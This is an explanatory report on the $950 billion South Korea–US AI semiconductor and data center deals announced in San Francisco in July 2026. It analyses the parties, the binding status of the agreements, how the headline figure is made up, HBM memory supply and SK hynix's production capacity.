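# The $950 billion South Korea–US AI deals of July 2026: who signed, what they cover and how much is binding

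## The San Francisco summit and the terms needed to read its deals

The South Korea–US AI deals of July 2026 are agreements between Korean conglomerates and American technology companies, which the South Korean government presented at a summit in San Francisco on July 24. The largest are chip partnerships worth $950 billion over five years. Samsung Electronics, the biggest maker of memory chips, signed a memorandum covering $200 billion with the US chip designer Broadcom. SK Group, which controls the memory maker SK hynix, agreed to pursue $750 billion in memory supply to Nvidia and other technology companies. Most of the total is money that American companies plan to spend on Korean chips. The Korea Herald's *San Francisco visit turns Lee's three flagship megaprojects into global investment* quotes the presidential policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, as saying "This is not an investment"; he called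 the agreements advance orders for memory. The deals also include separate agreements on data centers, AI services and robots.

### The summit at The Midway

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, hosted the summit at The Midway, an event venue in San Francisco, on his way to Brazil, Chile and Argentina. He first met separately with four American chief executives: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors; Hock Tan of Broadcom; Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. All four then joined him on stage, along with Samsung's Lee Jae-yong, SK's Chey Tae-won, Chung Euisun of Hyundai Motor Group and Lee Hae-jin, the founder of the internet company Naver. Soh Kim of Stanford University moderated, according to NVIDIA's *At AI Summit, South Korea Outlines Its AI Future*. *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable'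 in AI supply chains* (Nguyen, 2026) puts attendance at more than 230, including researchers, startup founders, investors and students. Nobody from Microsoft was on stage, but Rani Borkar, who heads its Azure hardware business, joined Lee, Huang, Tan and the Korean executives for dinner afterwards.

Kim had told foreign journalists beforehand that long-term contracts already under discussion would probably be announced all at once, according to *이대통령 순방서 대형 AI 계약 예고…김용범 “4700조원 맥락 이해할 숫자 나온다* (2026) in 헤럴드경제 미주판, the American edition of a Korean business daily. The day after the summit, South Korea's National Pension Service signed memorandums with six Silicon Valley venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. These memorandums are not part of the $950 billion.

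Lee opened the event with a speech that his office calls the San Francisco AI Declaration. It is in his name alone and sets no volumes, prices or deadlines for any company. Of the four proposals in Lee's *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only the first relates to the chip deals. It proposes that Korea be "a trusted manufacturing base for AI semiconductors", with production spread between the Seoul area and the provinces so that a crisis in one place does not stop supply. Lee presented the investment behind this, the "three megaprojects" his government unveiled in June, as a way to prevent future global chip shortages.

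The second proposal is about using AI. Lee offered Korean factories, cities and logistics centers as a test bed for the world's companies. He also promised an "AI for All" project, starting in late 2026, that would bring AI into public services for all 50 million citizens. Third, Korea would work with other countries, including developing ones, on AI tools that suit their languages and industries. The fourth proposal concerns safety and distribution. Lee pointed to Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since January, and to an "AI Universal Basic Society" in which education and healthcare remain guaranteed rights. He also said the companies had put together "a major AI investment initiative", which describes the data center plans better than the chip partnerships.

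### Memory stacks, accelerators and gigawatts

Huang said on stage that Nvidia could not have invented today's AI supercomputers without high-bandwidth memory, which he credited to Korea. He was being polite to his host, but Nvidia does depend on Korea for this memory.

An AI accelerator is a processor for AI work, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or the custom chips that Broadcom designs for cloud companies. It can do arithmetic far faster than a computer's ordinary memory can supply the numbers. This memory, called DRAM, holds whatever the computer is working on and loses its contents when the power goes off. In a typical server, DRAM sits on plug-in modules some centimeters from the processor, connected by comparatively few wires. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) also consists of DRAM chips, but the manufacturer stacks them and places the stack right beside the accelerator,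 where thousands of very short connections can link the two.

Under the lid of the finished product, a large flat processor sits in the middle, with small square stacks of memory along its edges. Each stack is thinner than a coin but may hold twelve layers of DRAM, with wires running vertically through them. The chip at the bottom of each stack, called the base die, gathers signals from the layers above and passes them to the processor through a sheet of fine wiring that lies under both.

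The current generation is HBM4. The article *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, reports that Samsung began commercial shipments in February 2026 and that its version runs at 11.7 gigabits per second, compared with at most 9.6 for the previous generation, HBM3E. That is the speed of each data line, and the HBM4 standard provides 2,048 lines per stack, so one stack can move about 3 terabytes per second. By the time of the summit, customers had received only samples of the next generation, HBM4E.

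Memory is one of several things a chip designer has to buy from other companies. A foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Broadcom depends on foundries for its accelerators. Samsung runs a foundry alongside its memory division and uses it to make the base dies for its own HBM4. Advanced packaging is the step that joins processor and memory stacks into a single unit. When they sit side by side on a wiring sheet, engineers call the layout 2.5D integration if the sheet is silicon and 2.3D if it is a cheaper organic material. Because an accelerator can't be finished without its memory stacks, a shortage of HBM can hold up a company that has all the processors it needs.

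The size of a data center plan is given in gigawatts (billions of watts), the electrical power a site can draw at any moment. According to NVIDIA's account of the summit, the AI installation at one of Naver's data centers is to grow to a total of 200 megawatts, or roughly 100,000 GPUs of the Vera Rubin generation. That is 2 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of cooling, networking and everything else on the site, or about half a million GPUs per gigawatt. Kim's total for the data center plans was about 5 gigawatts and 2 million GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, which roughly agrees with NVIDIA's figures.

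### Why buyers wanted five years of supply

Three companies make practically all HBM, and two of them are Korean. The market research firm Counterpoint tracks their shares of revenue, and Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives these figures:

| Supplier | HBM, Q2 2025 | HBM, Q2 2026 | All DRAM, Q2 2025 | All DRAM, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix (South Korea) | 64% | 50% | 39% | 25% |
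| Samsung (South Korea) | 15% | 33% | 33% | 38% |
| Micron (US) | 21% | 18% | 22% | 24% |
| CXMT (China) | – | – | 4% | 10% |

An American company that wanted HBM in the spring of 2026 could buy it from Micron, which had less than a fifth of the market, or from a Korean firm. The ranking of the Korean firms is less settled than the table suggests. The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion in HBM revenue against $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The estimate is rough because Bernstein inferred it from regional export statistics.

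Prices give the best measure of the shortage. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, contract prices for conventional DRAM, which large buyers negotiate directly with the makers, rose by about 93–98%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in TelecomLead's *DRAM Revenue Soars 81% to $97 bn*. By the third quarter, when the summit took place, the industry's quarterly revenue had roughly doubled from $97 billion to more than $192.6 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Most of this growth came from higher prices. Counterpoint put third-quarter revenue 369% above the year before, with shipments up only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Producers were adding capacity, but TrendForce's *2Q26 Revenue Ranking among DRAM Suppliers* found that supply was still growing more slowly than demand.

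Prices rose most steeply for ordinary DRAM rather than HBM. 李 notes in *三星2026年Q2夺回DRAM全球第一，市占39%重登王座*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that HBM3E prices were lower in the second quarter than a year earlier, while ordinary DRAM prices kept rising. In 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents, which create more work for a server's general-purpose processors (CPUs), each of which needs its own DRAM. Cloud AI systems used to have four GPUs for each CPU and now have about two.

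The two kinds of memory also share factory capacity. When SK hynix ran into delays with HBM4, it shifted part of its capacity to ordinary server and low-power DRAM, according to TrendForce's analysis in 권's article. A buyer who wants HBM some years from now is in effect competing with server memory buyers for that capacity, so an early reservation is worth more than the HBM price alone would suggest.

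Counterpoint expects the main new memory factories to start production only in 2028. Its analyst Jeongku Choi said customers had stopped focusing on price and were competing to secure supply, 凤凰网 reported. *Samsung Elec, SK Group seal $950b deals*, a Reuters report on DealStreetAsia, includes a similar account from SK's chairman, Chey. He said that Tan expected Broadcom's memory demand to exceed the available supply, that Anthropic regularly asked about future chips, and that OpenAI had urged SK to sell to it directly. He joked that Huang would find his own five-year figures too low by their next meeting.

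Orders for memory support what Chey says about scarcity, though saying it also helps him sell memory. North American cloud companies that had already signed multi-year agreements ordered additional server memory in the third quarter, and TrendForce identified those extra orders as the main reason contract prices rose, Evertiq reported.

The memory makers had their own reason to want long contracts. A memory factory takes years to build, and the industry has a history of expanding in a boom and then selling into a glut. A buyer who commits for five years takes on some of that risk. Kim said that if the Korean companies produce the chips, the customers will buy them in the expanded volumes, and the makers can plan production "with far greater stability".

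### Memorandums, letters of intent and long-term agreements

Reports from the summit described SK's deals in terms with quite different legal meanings. The Korea Herald wrote that SK "agreed to pursue" supply partnerships, and published a photograph of Chey and Huang after they signed a memorandum of understanding. Yi (2026), in *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain*, wrote that SK had signed long-term agreements. *Korean, global tech firms agree on $950 bil. cooperation projects* (2026), a Yonhap news agency report in The Korea Times, refers to "a long-term deal".

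A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a signed statement of what the parties intend to do. It normally doesn't legally require them to buy, sell or invest, though some clauses, such as those on confidentiality, may be binding. Companies use MOUs to show that talks are serious and to agree on the outline of a deal before lawyers settle the details.

A letter of intent (LOI) states that the parties plan to conclude a specific agreement, and often outlines its main terms. It is also normally unenforceable on price and volume. Courts generally look at a document's wording rather than its title, so a document titled "memorandum" can be binding if its text shows that the parties intended it to be.

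In the memory business, a long-term agreement (LTA) is a supply contract that runs for several years, usually five at SK hynix. It can include customer deposits, which give the seller some protection if the buyer backs out. Some supply contracts in other industries go further with a "take-or-pay" clause, which makes the customer pay for a minimum quantity whether or not it accepts delivery. How firmly an LTA binds a buyer depends on terms like these, which companies rarely publish.

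LTAs usually set a price floor and ceiling, as 李 explains. If a contract allows a price between $80 and $120 for some quantity of memory, the customer pays $120 when the market price rises to $200 and $80 when it falls to $50. Because the price can move within that range, the value of five years of supply is uncertain even when the volume is firm.

SK hynix signed LTAs earlier than its rivals did, and 李 names the prices they locked in, along with cheaper HBM, as a reason its share of the DRAM market shrank while prices soared. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reproduces TrendForce figures showing that the company's share fell from 28.8% in the first quarter of 2026 to 24.9% in the second, although its revenue rose by more than a third. Its share recovered to 28.7% in the third quarter.

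Contracts of this kind were spreading well beyond the companies at the summit. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes large buyers generally relying less on the spot market, where memory sells at the current price. TrendForce estimated that by the end of the year, price ceilings in LTAs applied to nearly half of the volume customers were buying.

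## How the $950 billion is made up

The headline figure is the sum of SK Group's $750 billion in partnerships and Samsung's $200 billion. Spread evenly over five years, it comes to $190 billion a year, of which $150 billion is SK's and $40 billion is Samsung's.

SK's part of the deals is large even compared with SK hynix's record sales. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports revenue of 104.6 trillion won, or $78.1 billion, for the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, $150 billion a year is a little under half of the company's annual sales. But *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that revenue grew 328% in twelve months, so a year earlier SK hynix was selling about $73 billion of chips a year at the same exchange rate, or half of what the partnerships would bring in. The $750 billion makes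 sense only if memory stays expensive or volumes grow a great deal, and reports of Kim Yong-beom's briefing contain no prices or volumes to check it against.

### The six agreements

South Korea's science ministry, which organized the summit, counts six agreements between Korean and foreign companies. The ministry's list appears in 서 (2026), *샌프란시스코서 글로벌 AI 투자 이니셔티브…9500억 달러 반도체 협력*. The table adds the type of document, based on Nam and Lee (2026), *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms*; 송 (2026), *靑 "삼성·SK, 9500억달러 반도체 협력"...한미 'AI 혈맹' 구축*; and SK Group's joint press release with NVIDIA (2026).

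| Parties | Subject | Stated value | Document | Inside the $950 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics, Broadcom | Memory and foundry work, 2026–2030 | $200 billion | Memorandum of understanding | Yes |
| SK hynix, SK Telecom, Nvidia | Memory purchases; data centers of up to 2 GW | $500 billion | Letters of intent | Yes, though the data center share is unclear |
| SK hynix, Microsoft | Memory purchases | None | Agreement to pursue long-term supply | Apparently, within SK's $750 billion |
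| SK Telecom, Anthropic | Gigawatt-scale data center project | None | Memorandum of understanding | No |
| Naver, Nvidia (with Brookfield) | AI data centers | $10 billion | Investment agreement with Nvidia; nonbinding financing agreement with Brookfield | No |
| Samsung SDS, Anthropic | AI services and training of engineers | None | Strategic partnership agreement | No |

For the SK–Nvidia deal, the table follows the companies' own release rather than the photo caption in The Korea Herald.

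Only three of the six agreements have a stated value, totaling $710 billion. That includes Naver's $10 billion for data centers, which is not part of the $950 billion chip total, so the listed agreements account for $700 billion of it. The remaining $250 billion is part of SK's share, but the ministry does not assign it to any agreement.

OpenAI is not a party to any of the six deals, although Sam Altman was on stage. Neither is Hyundai Motor Group, whose robot and self-driving plans the ministry describes separately. Microsoft is on the list, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, took part only by video. The list also leaves out SK Telecom's plan to expand its work with Amazon Web Services, and the ministry's own memorandum with the chip designer AMD from the day before the summit. One of the financiers, the investment firm Brookfield, is Canadian. It may provide up to $9 billion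 of Naver's $10 billion.

### Memory and data centers in the same figure

The presidential office and Nvidia describe what looks like the same money in different ways. According to 송's (2026) report of the official briefing, *삼성·SK, 빅테크와 1375조 반도체 동맹…'AI 3대 프로젝트' 가동(종합)*, SK's $750 billion is entirely for long-term supply of advanced memory, and the data centers, about 5 gigawatts of them, are a separate item. Nguyen's English-language account on the president's website likewise describes a $950 billion semiconductor partnership "as well as" cooperation on data centers and physical AI. 송 also reports that Kim described the advance orders as firm.

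SK and Nvidia, however, use "$500-billion-plus" for an initiative that combines SK hynix's memory partnership with an SK Telecom data center of up to 2 gigawatts. The science ministry also gives a single value, $500 billion, for memory purchases and data centers together. The difference affects the headline figure because the presidential office counted the Nvidia partnership within SK's $750 billion, according to the Reuters report on DealStreetAsia. Some of what Kim called advance orders for memory may therefore be the cost of building data centers in Korea.

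Nvidia pays SK hynix for memory, a Korean export, while SK Telecom pays Nvidia for processors, a Korean import. Adding these payments together gives the amount of business between the two groups but overstates what Korea earns from it.

The $950 billion also counts some memory twice. SK hynix sells HBM4 memory to Nvidia, which uses it in the Vera Rubin systems that SK Telecom, another SK company, is to buy for its data center. A total that includes both sales counts the value of that memory once on its own and again as part of the systems.

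The companies have not published a split, but Naver's project allows a rough guess at the size of the data center part. Nam and Lee report that Naver has lined up $10 billion for a 200-megawatt installation and will have to raise the rest of the money itself. That makes at least $50 billion per gigawatt, or about $100 billion for SK Telecom's 2 gigawatts. The guess could be well off, since the ministry describes Brookfield's money as support for a gigawatt-scale site, and SK Telecom may pay different prices. Still, $100 billion is good enough to show what each way of reading the official statements does to the total:

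| Reading (billions of dollars) | Memory for Nvidia | Memory for SK's other customers | Samsung–Broadcom | Data centers inside the headline | Korean chip business inside the headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The $500 billion is all memory | 500 | 250 | 200 | 0 | 950 |
| The $500 billion includes data centers, but SK's $750 billion does not | 400 | 350 | 200 | 0 | 950 |
| Both figures include data centers | 400 | 250 | 200 | 100 | 850 |

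If the $500 billion covers only memory, Kim's description is correct. But then the figure includes nothing for the data center that SK and Nvidia name first in their announcement, and the ministry misread the deal.

Kim would also be right about memory if the $500 billion included data centers and the $750 billion did not. But that reading requires a further $100 billion of orders from SK's other customers, and it conflicts with the presidential office's statement that the $750 billion includes the full value of the Nvidia partnership.

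The most likely reading is that both figures include data centers. This fits the companies' release, the ministry's list and the inclusion of the Nvidia deal in SK's total. It conflicts only with Kim's description of the whole sum as memory. Kim may have been simplifying for a press briefing, but he may also have seen an unpublished breakdown, so this reading is far from certain.

On that reading, Korean companies would sell about $850 billion of chips and related services, and SK Telecom would spend about $100 billion. If SK Telecom spent all of that with American suppliers, the net flow to Korea would be about $750 billion. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because part of the cost of a data center is land, construction and power equipment, much of which SK Telecom can buy in Korea.

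Memory makes up most of the $500 billion SK–Nvidia deal. For data centers to account for even half, they would have to cost $125 billion per gigawatt, two and a half times as much as Naver's.

Analysts and journalists have also had trouble establishing whether the $950 billion includes data center spending. TrendForce's *South Korea Announces US$950 Billion AI Semiconductor Cooperation* (2026) notes that the SK–Nvidia value covers both memory and data centers, but treats the 5-gigawatt data center program as separate from the $950 billion. Reports of Kim's briefing list SK Telecom's 2 gigawatts under that program, so the cost of those 2 gigawatts can't be both fully included in the total and fully separate from it.

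Other reports apply the figure more broadly. *삼성·SK, 글로벌 AI 공급망 핵심축으로…빅테크와 1389조원 협력 시동* (전, 2026) says the $950 billion covers AI infrastructure in general, including data centers. *국내 기업·글로벌 빅테크, 9500억달러 AI 반도체 협력 추진한다* (유, 2026) says it covers chips, data centers and physical AI. The total can't include physical AI, because the Samsung and SK shares already add up to $950 billion and neither involves Hyundai's robots or cars. Data centers can be part of the total only through SK's deal with Nvidia.

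### The remaining $250 billion

Subtracting the Nvidia partnership's $500 billion from SK's $750 billion leaves $250 billion. This is a maximum, because SK and Nvidia describe their figure as "$500-billion-plus". The remainder is larger than the Samsung–Broadcom deal, but much less is known about what makes up the remainder.

Official statements name only Microsoft as a buyer for the remainder. MLex's *South Korea unveils nearly $1tr in AI initiatives at San Francisco event* (2026), which summarizes those statements, lists Nvidia, Broadcom and Microsoft as the companies buying memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Broadcom's deal is with Samsung, which leaves Microsoft as SK's second customer. But the Microsoft agreement is cautiously worded and has no stated value. Nam and Lee report that the two companies agreed to explore ways of supplying Microsoft with server memory over the medium to long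 term. If Microsoft alone accounted for the remainder, it would be planning to spend $50 billion a year on memory from a single supplier.

There are probably other buyers. According to DealStreetAsia, Amodei said at the time of the summit that Anthropic had signed supply deals with both Samsung and SK hynix, but he gave no details. Chey's remarks about OpenAI and Broadcom also suggest other buyers, though a request for more chips is not an order. Neither man said how much of the $750 billion, if any, would come from these companies.

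SK hynix has since disclosed more about its contracts, but this hasn't resolved the question. Five days after the summit, it announced that it had signed long-term agreements with about ten customers. Money Today's *Secured five years of demand... SK Hynix signs long-term contracts* (2026) reports that they include Nvidia and Microsoft. On the earnings call that day, the company said it was "difficult to specify the exact proportion of total sales" under such agreements (Song and Choi, *LTA Contracts Typically Last 5 Years*, 2026). The Investor's *Chipmaker secures five-year supply deals as HBM demand drives capacity expansion* reports that executives declined to give the share.

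Hsiao reports that the number of customers had risen to 14 by October 28, and Ganglani adds that the agreements covered more than half of SK hynix's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. That is close to the share of current sales that $150 billion a year would represent, which makes the $750 billion more believable as an order of magnitude. It doesn't confirm the figure, because the agreements let prices move with the market, so a share of capacity can't be converted into a fixed sum. It is also unclear whether the 14 customers are the ones Kim had in mind. Some may have signed after July, and some may not be American or have anything to do with AI data centers. As of late October, SK hynix had not published a dollar breakdown by buyer.

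### "Up to", "more than" and the exchange rate

Reports also disagree about whether Samsung's $200 billion is a maximum or a minimum. The Reuters story on DealStreetAsia gives the figure as "up to $200 billion". Samsung announced that the companies expect the collaboration to be worth "more than $200 billion" across memory and foundry work, according to StorageNewsletter's *Samsung Electronics and Broadcom Expand Strategic Collaboration Across Memory and Foundry Technologies* (2026). A second Reuters story, Yang's *Samsung Elec wins $200 billion Broadcom AI chip partnership, boosting foundry push*, also says the sum should exceed $200 billion by 2030, so "up to" is probably a mistake. The presidential office used a flat $200 billion, which it needed to reach a total of exactly $950 billion.

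The five-year periods may differ slightly between the two companies. The ministry dates the Samsung–Broadcom deal from 2026 to 2030, which left less than four and a half years when the companies signed in late July. Kim said only that SK's supply would cover the next five years, which could take it into 2031. The difference has little effect on the total but slightly raises the yearly rate Samsung would need.

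The total in won varies from 1,375 trillion to 1,391 trillion only because the sources used different exchange rates. Kim used 1,375 trillion, which implies about 1,447 won to the dollar. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, put the same figure in the title of a Facebook post about the summit dinner, according to *“Another bottle of beer?” Jensen Huang’s joke* by the Edaily reporter Kim (2026). 전 arrived at 1,389.9 trillion using a rate of about 1,463, and 유 at 1,391 trillion using about 1,464. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is 16 trillion won, or roughly $11 billion.

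The companies and the government state the values in dollars, so their won equivalents change with the exchange rate. At the rate Ganglani used in late October, about 1,339 won to the dollar, $950 billion was worth about 1,272 trillion won, about 100 trillion won less than the figure Kim announced in July.

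## SK Group's memory supply to Nvidia, Microsoft and others

If data centers account for at most $100 billion of SK's deal with Nvidia, Nvidia plans to buy $400–500 billion of memory from SK hynix over five years, or $80–100 billion a year. SK hynix earns far less than that from HBM today. Bernstein's estimate for the third quarter of 2026 is $7.6 billion from all customers, or about $30 billion a year. To earn $80 billion a year from Nvidia alone, SK hynix would probably have to make much more HBM, charge more for it, and sell Nvidia a lot of other memory too.

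### What each company gets

In their joint release, Nvidia and SK Group describe what Nvidia gets as "a stable supply of next-generation AI memory". They published no quantities or prices. The supply arrangement dates from a June agreement, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and SK Group enter $500 billion AI partnership* includes in the $500 billion.

Nvidia needs this memory to be ready when its processors are. TrendForce notes that an accelerator often takes several years to design and test, and the memory maker has to develop the HBM alongside it. The customer then "qualifies" the memory by testing whether the stacks run reliably at the required speed in its own product before it accepts large shipments. A replacement supplier would have to pass the same tests, so Nvidia can't switch quickly if its current supplier runs short. It has to settle specifications and volumes for accelerators it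 is still designing.

The main benefit for SK hynix is a customer for its new factories. Nvidia was already its biggest customer in the first half of 2026, according to *Nvidia memory demand widens the gap between SK Hynix and Samsung* (Tsai, 2026). At SK hynix's third-quarter pace of sales, $80–100 billion a year would be between a quarter and a third of its revenue, which is a lot to expect from one buyer. *SK hynix adds second major customer as Nvidia misses Samsung's top five* (Wang, 2026) reports that another customer also accounted for more than 10% of SK hynix's revenue in the first half.

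The companies also plan to develop memory together, including HBM, for uses ranging from training language models to running AI agents and robots. They have not named a product or date. Such joint work matters more now that Nvidia designs part of HBM's internal structure itself, according to *엔비디아가 바꾼 HBM 룰…삼성 '수직통합'·SK '개방연합' 격돌* (서, 2026). The article contrasts Samsung's "vertical integration" with SK's "open alliance". Unlike Samsung, SK hynix uses an outside foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, to make the base die of its HBM4.

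Seeing Nvidia's designs early helps SK hynix prepare its production, but the arrangement is not exclusive. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in November that his company had also developed HBM3E and HBM4 jointly with Nvidia, working on taller stacks and lower power use (권, 2026, *마이크론 CEO "2027년 물량 75% 판매"…엔비디아와 협력 지속*). Nvidia may also find it easier to have several suppliers build the same part as it owns more of the design.

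### The Nvidia products that use it

HBM4 goes first into Vera Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation of AI systems, which pairs Rubin graphics processors (GPUs) with a general-purpose processor called Vera. A Rubin GPU carries eight stacks of HBM4, each with twelve layers of DRAM, for a total of 288 gigabytes. SK hynix began mass shipments of these stacks to Nvidia at the end of June, according to industry sources cited in *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (Wang, 2026).

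Besides HBM, Vera Rubin needs a lot of low-power DRAM, the kind of memory used in phones. Each Vera processor serves two Rubin GPUs and can have up to 1.5 terabytes of it. In April, SK hynix (2026) started mass production of a 192-gigabyte low-power DRAM module, called SOCAMM2, that it designed for Vera Rubin. Eight modules fill one Vera processor. A fully equipped system therefore has more than two and a half times as many gigabytes of low-power DRAM as of HBM. This helps explain how Nvidia's bill could grow so far beyond SK hynix's present HBM sales.

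Lifford (2026), in *What the SK hynix-NVIDIA partnership means for AI chips*, adds two smaller product lines from the June agreement, RTX Spark personal computers and Jetson Thor robot computers. Machines of this size generally use low-power DRAM, which widens the range of memory SK hynix can sell to Nvidia, but a robot needs far less memory than a data center.

### Microsoft's server memory

Microsoft's agreement covers memory for the servers in its AI data centers. *SK Forms 1,100 Trillion Won AI Memory and Factory Alliance with NVIDIA* (Kim, 2026), published by Edaily, gives the fullest account. SK hynix is to supply Microsoft with AI server memory over the medium to long term, and the two companies will develop new memory products together. They plan to test these products in working servers and then establish new standards for AI server memory.

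The standards could be valuable. Server memory normally follows common specifications, so a cloud company can use modules from any of the big makers. If SK hynix helps to write a new specification and tests it in Microsoft's own machines, it should be ready to sell the product before its rivals. They could still catch up, since a standard only one company can supply would be of little use to Microsoft.

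Reports differ on how firm the Microsoft agreement was on the day of the summit. Kim wrote that SK hynix had signed a supply agreement, while Nam and Lee wrote that the companies had agreed to explore one. Money Today's report that Microsoft was among SK hynix's long-term contract customers five days later suggests either that Kim was closer to the truth or that the companies signed an agreement soon after the summit.

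Microsoft was also an existing customer. In early 2026, Windows Central's *Microsoft has reportedly scored a massive memory deal with SK Hynix* relayed a Bloomberg report that SK hynix was the only memory supplier for Maia 200, an AI accelerator Microsoft designed for its own data centers. Maia 200 uses HBM, and the July agreement adds the server memory used alongside general-purpose processors, the part of the market where prices were rising fastest.

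### Anthropic, OpenAI and Broadcom

Kim also attributes the other $250 billion of SK's total to projects with "Microsoft, Anthropic and others", while the official statements name only Microsoft. (The English version of the article, apparently a machine translation, calls Anthropic "Entropic" here.) But "projects" could include the data center that SK Telecom and Anthropic are planning, so this doesn't show that Anthropic is buying memory as part of the $250 billion.

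Amodei provided better evidence when he said Anthropic had signed supply deals with SK hynix and Samsung. Anthropic had also named both companies, along with Micron, as partners when it raised money in May, DealStreetAsia reports. An AI company that rents its computers has no obvious need to buy memory directly, but Chey said Anthropic was moving beyond developing models and building its own computing capacity. Reuters had reported that Anthropic was considering designing its own chips, which would need HBM. Amodei did not comment on that report.

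Much of what is known about the other customers comes from Chey's descriptions of private conversations:

| Customer | Agreement with SK hynix | What Chey said about demand |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Letters of intent, following a supply agreement in June | Its five-year figures could soon prove too low |
| Microsoft | Agreement on server memory | – |
| Anthropic | Supply deal, according to Amodei; terms unpublished | It regularly asks about future chips |
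| OpenAI | None announced at the summit | It urged SK to supply it directly |
| Broadcom | None announced at the summit | Tan expects its demand to exceed supply |

In June, Broadcom was already securing memory for 2029, according to 박 (2026), in *"돈으로도 못 구한다"…AI가 바꾼 메모리 산업*. It chose Samsung as its supplier at the summit, but Broadcom and OpenAI may be among the unnamed companies that have since signed long-term agreements with SK hynix.

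### Why a new factory adds less HBM than its size suggests

SK hynix said on its October earnings call that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The company is building as fast as it can, but memory plants take years to build.

A new memory plant takes roughly three years to reach full output, judging by SK hynix's M15X in Cheongju, in central South Korea. SK hynix opened M15X ahead of schedule in October 2025, after two years of construction, and began moving in equipment for HBM production, asiae.co.kr reported at the time. The company expects the plant to reach full capacity at the end of 2026, a little over three years after construction began. On the same schedule, a plant that broke ground on the day of the San Francisco summit would reach full output in the autumn of 2029, after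 three of the five years covered by SK's partnerships had passed. The supply for those first three years has to come from plants that were already standing or under construction in July 2026.

The next one is at Yongin, south of Seoul, where SK hynix plans to open the first cleanroom (the dust-free hall where chips are made) in early 2027. SK hynix (2026) gave that date in its second-quarter results and said it would carry out later projects in phases, depending on demand. These include P&T7, a packaging plant, and M17, a Cheongju plant for NAND, the flash memory used for storage. Money Today puts the company's 2026 equipment spending in the high 40 trillions of won, roughly $33 billion at the July exchange rate.

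SK hynix also said in October that, to avoid building too much, it would put up the shells of new plants early but open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. The empty buildings are a fairly cheap way to save construction time if orders keep coming, and SK hynix will not yet have bought the machines if they don't.

Even a finished plant doesn't turn all of its capacity into HBM. Manufacturers measure capacity in wafers, the silicon discs on which they make chips. HBM chips are larger than ordinary DRAM chips, partly because the vertical wiring takes up space, so a wafer of HBM holds fewer bits of memory. TrendForce adds that manufacturers have to install and adjust new equipment, and customers have to approve the product, before extra wafers become memory they can sell.

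The stacking takes place on separate production lines, which thin the wafers, cut them into chips, bond the layers and test the result. In November SK hynix was discussing orders for more of this equipment, according to suppliers quoted in *“AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다* (권, 2026). They expect it to go into P&T6, a former chip plant in Cheongju that SK hynix is converting to HBM, in the first half of 2027. One supplier said the site could process more than 20,000 additional wafers of HBM a month at full capacity. P&T6 can only package DRAM made at another plant, so those wafers have to come from M15X or from lines that now make ordinary memory.

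SK hynix faces an awkward choice over how many wafers to give HBM, because ordinary DRAM has lately been more profitable. Its finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, said in October that the company had settled 2027 HBM volumes and prices with its main customers, and that the new prices reflected the higher value of HBM4. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*, reports that Kim expected the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow considerably, though he did not say it would close. The new prices still give SK hynix less reason to keep wafers back from HBM.

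Yield, the share of products that work, also determines how much HBM a plant produces. One bad layer can ruin a whole stack, so small defects add up. SK hynix reduced this risk by starting HBM4 with a type of DRAM it had already used in HBM3E. Samsung chose a newer type, which can be faster and use less power but is harder to make at first, as 박 explains in the article on Counterpoint's market shares. SK hynix said on a call in October that its HBM4 yield had beaten the plan and that it had raised its target. Reports of the call give no percentage, so it is hard to tell how much extra memory this means.

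### Eight layers instead of twelve

SK hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in shipments and revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026, although mass shipments to Nvidia had begun only at the end of June. In August, Nvidia reportedly asked SK hynix and Samsung to make eight-layer stacks a larger share of the HBM4 they supply for Vera Rubin (Wang (2026), in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). The two companies aim to begin shipping the eight-layer version in volume in the second quarter of 2027, while Nvidia reconsiders the memory for Rubin Ultra, its next accelerator (Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*).

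The table shows why a buyer might want a smaller stack. Current HBM4 layers hold 3 gigabytes each. The table starts with 2,400 DRAM chips and assumes, for illustration, that each layer has a 1% chance of spoiling its stack.

| | Twelve layers | Eight layers |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per stack | 36 GB | 24 GB |
| Memory per Rubin GPU (eight stacks) | 288 GB | 192 GB |
| Stacks from 2,400 chips, without losses | 200 | 300 |
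| Good stacks, with losses | 177 | 277 |

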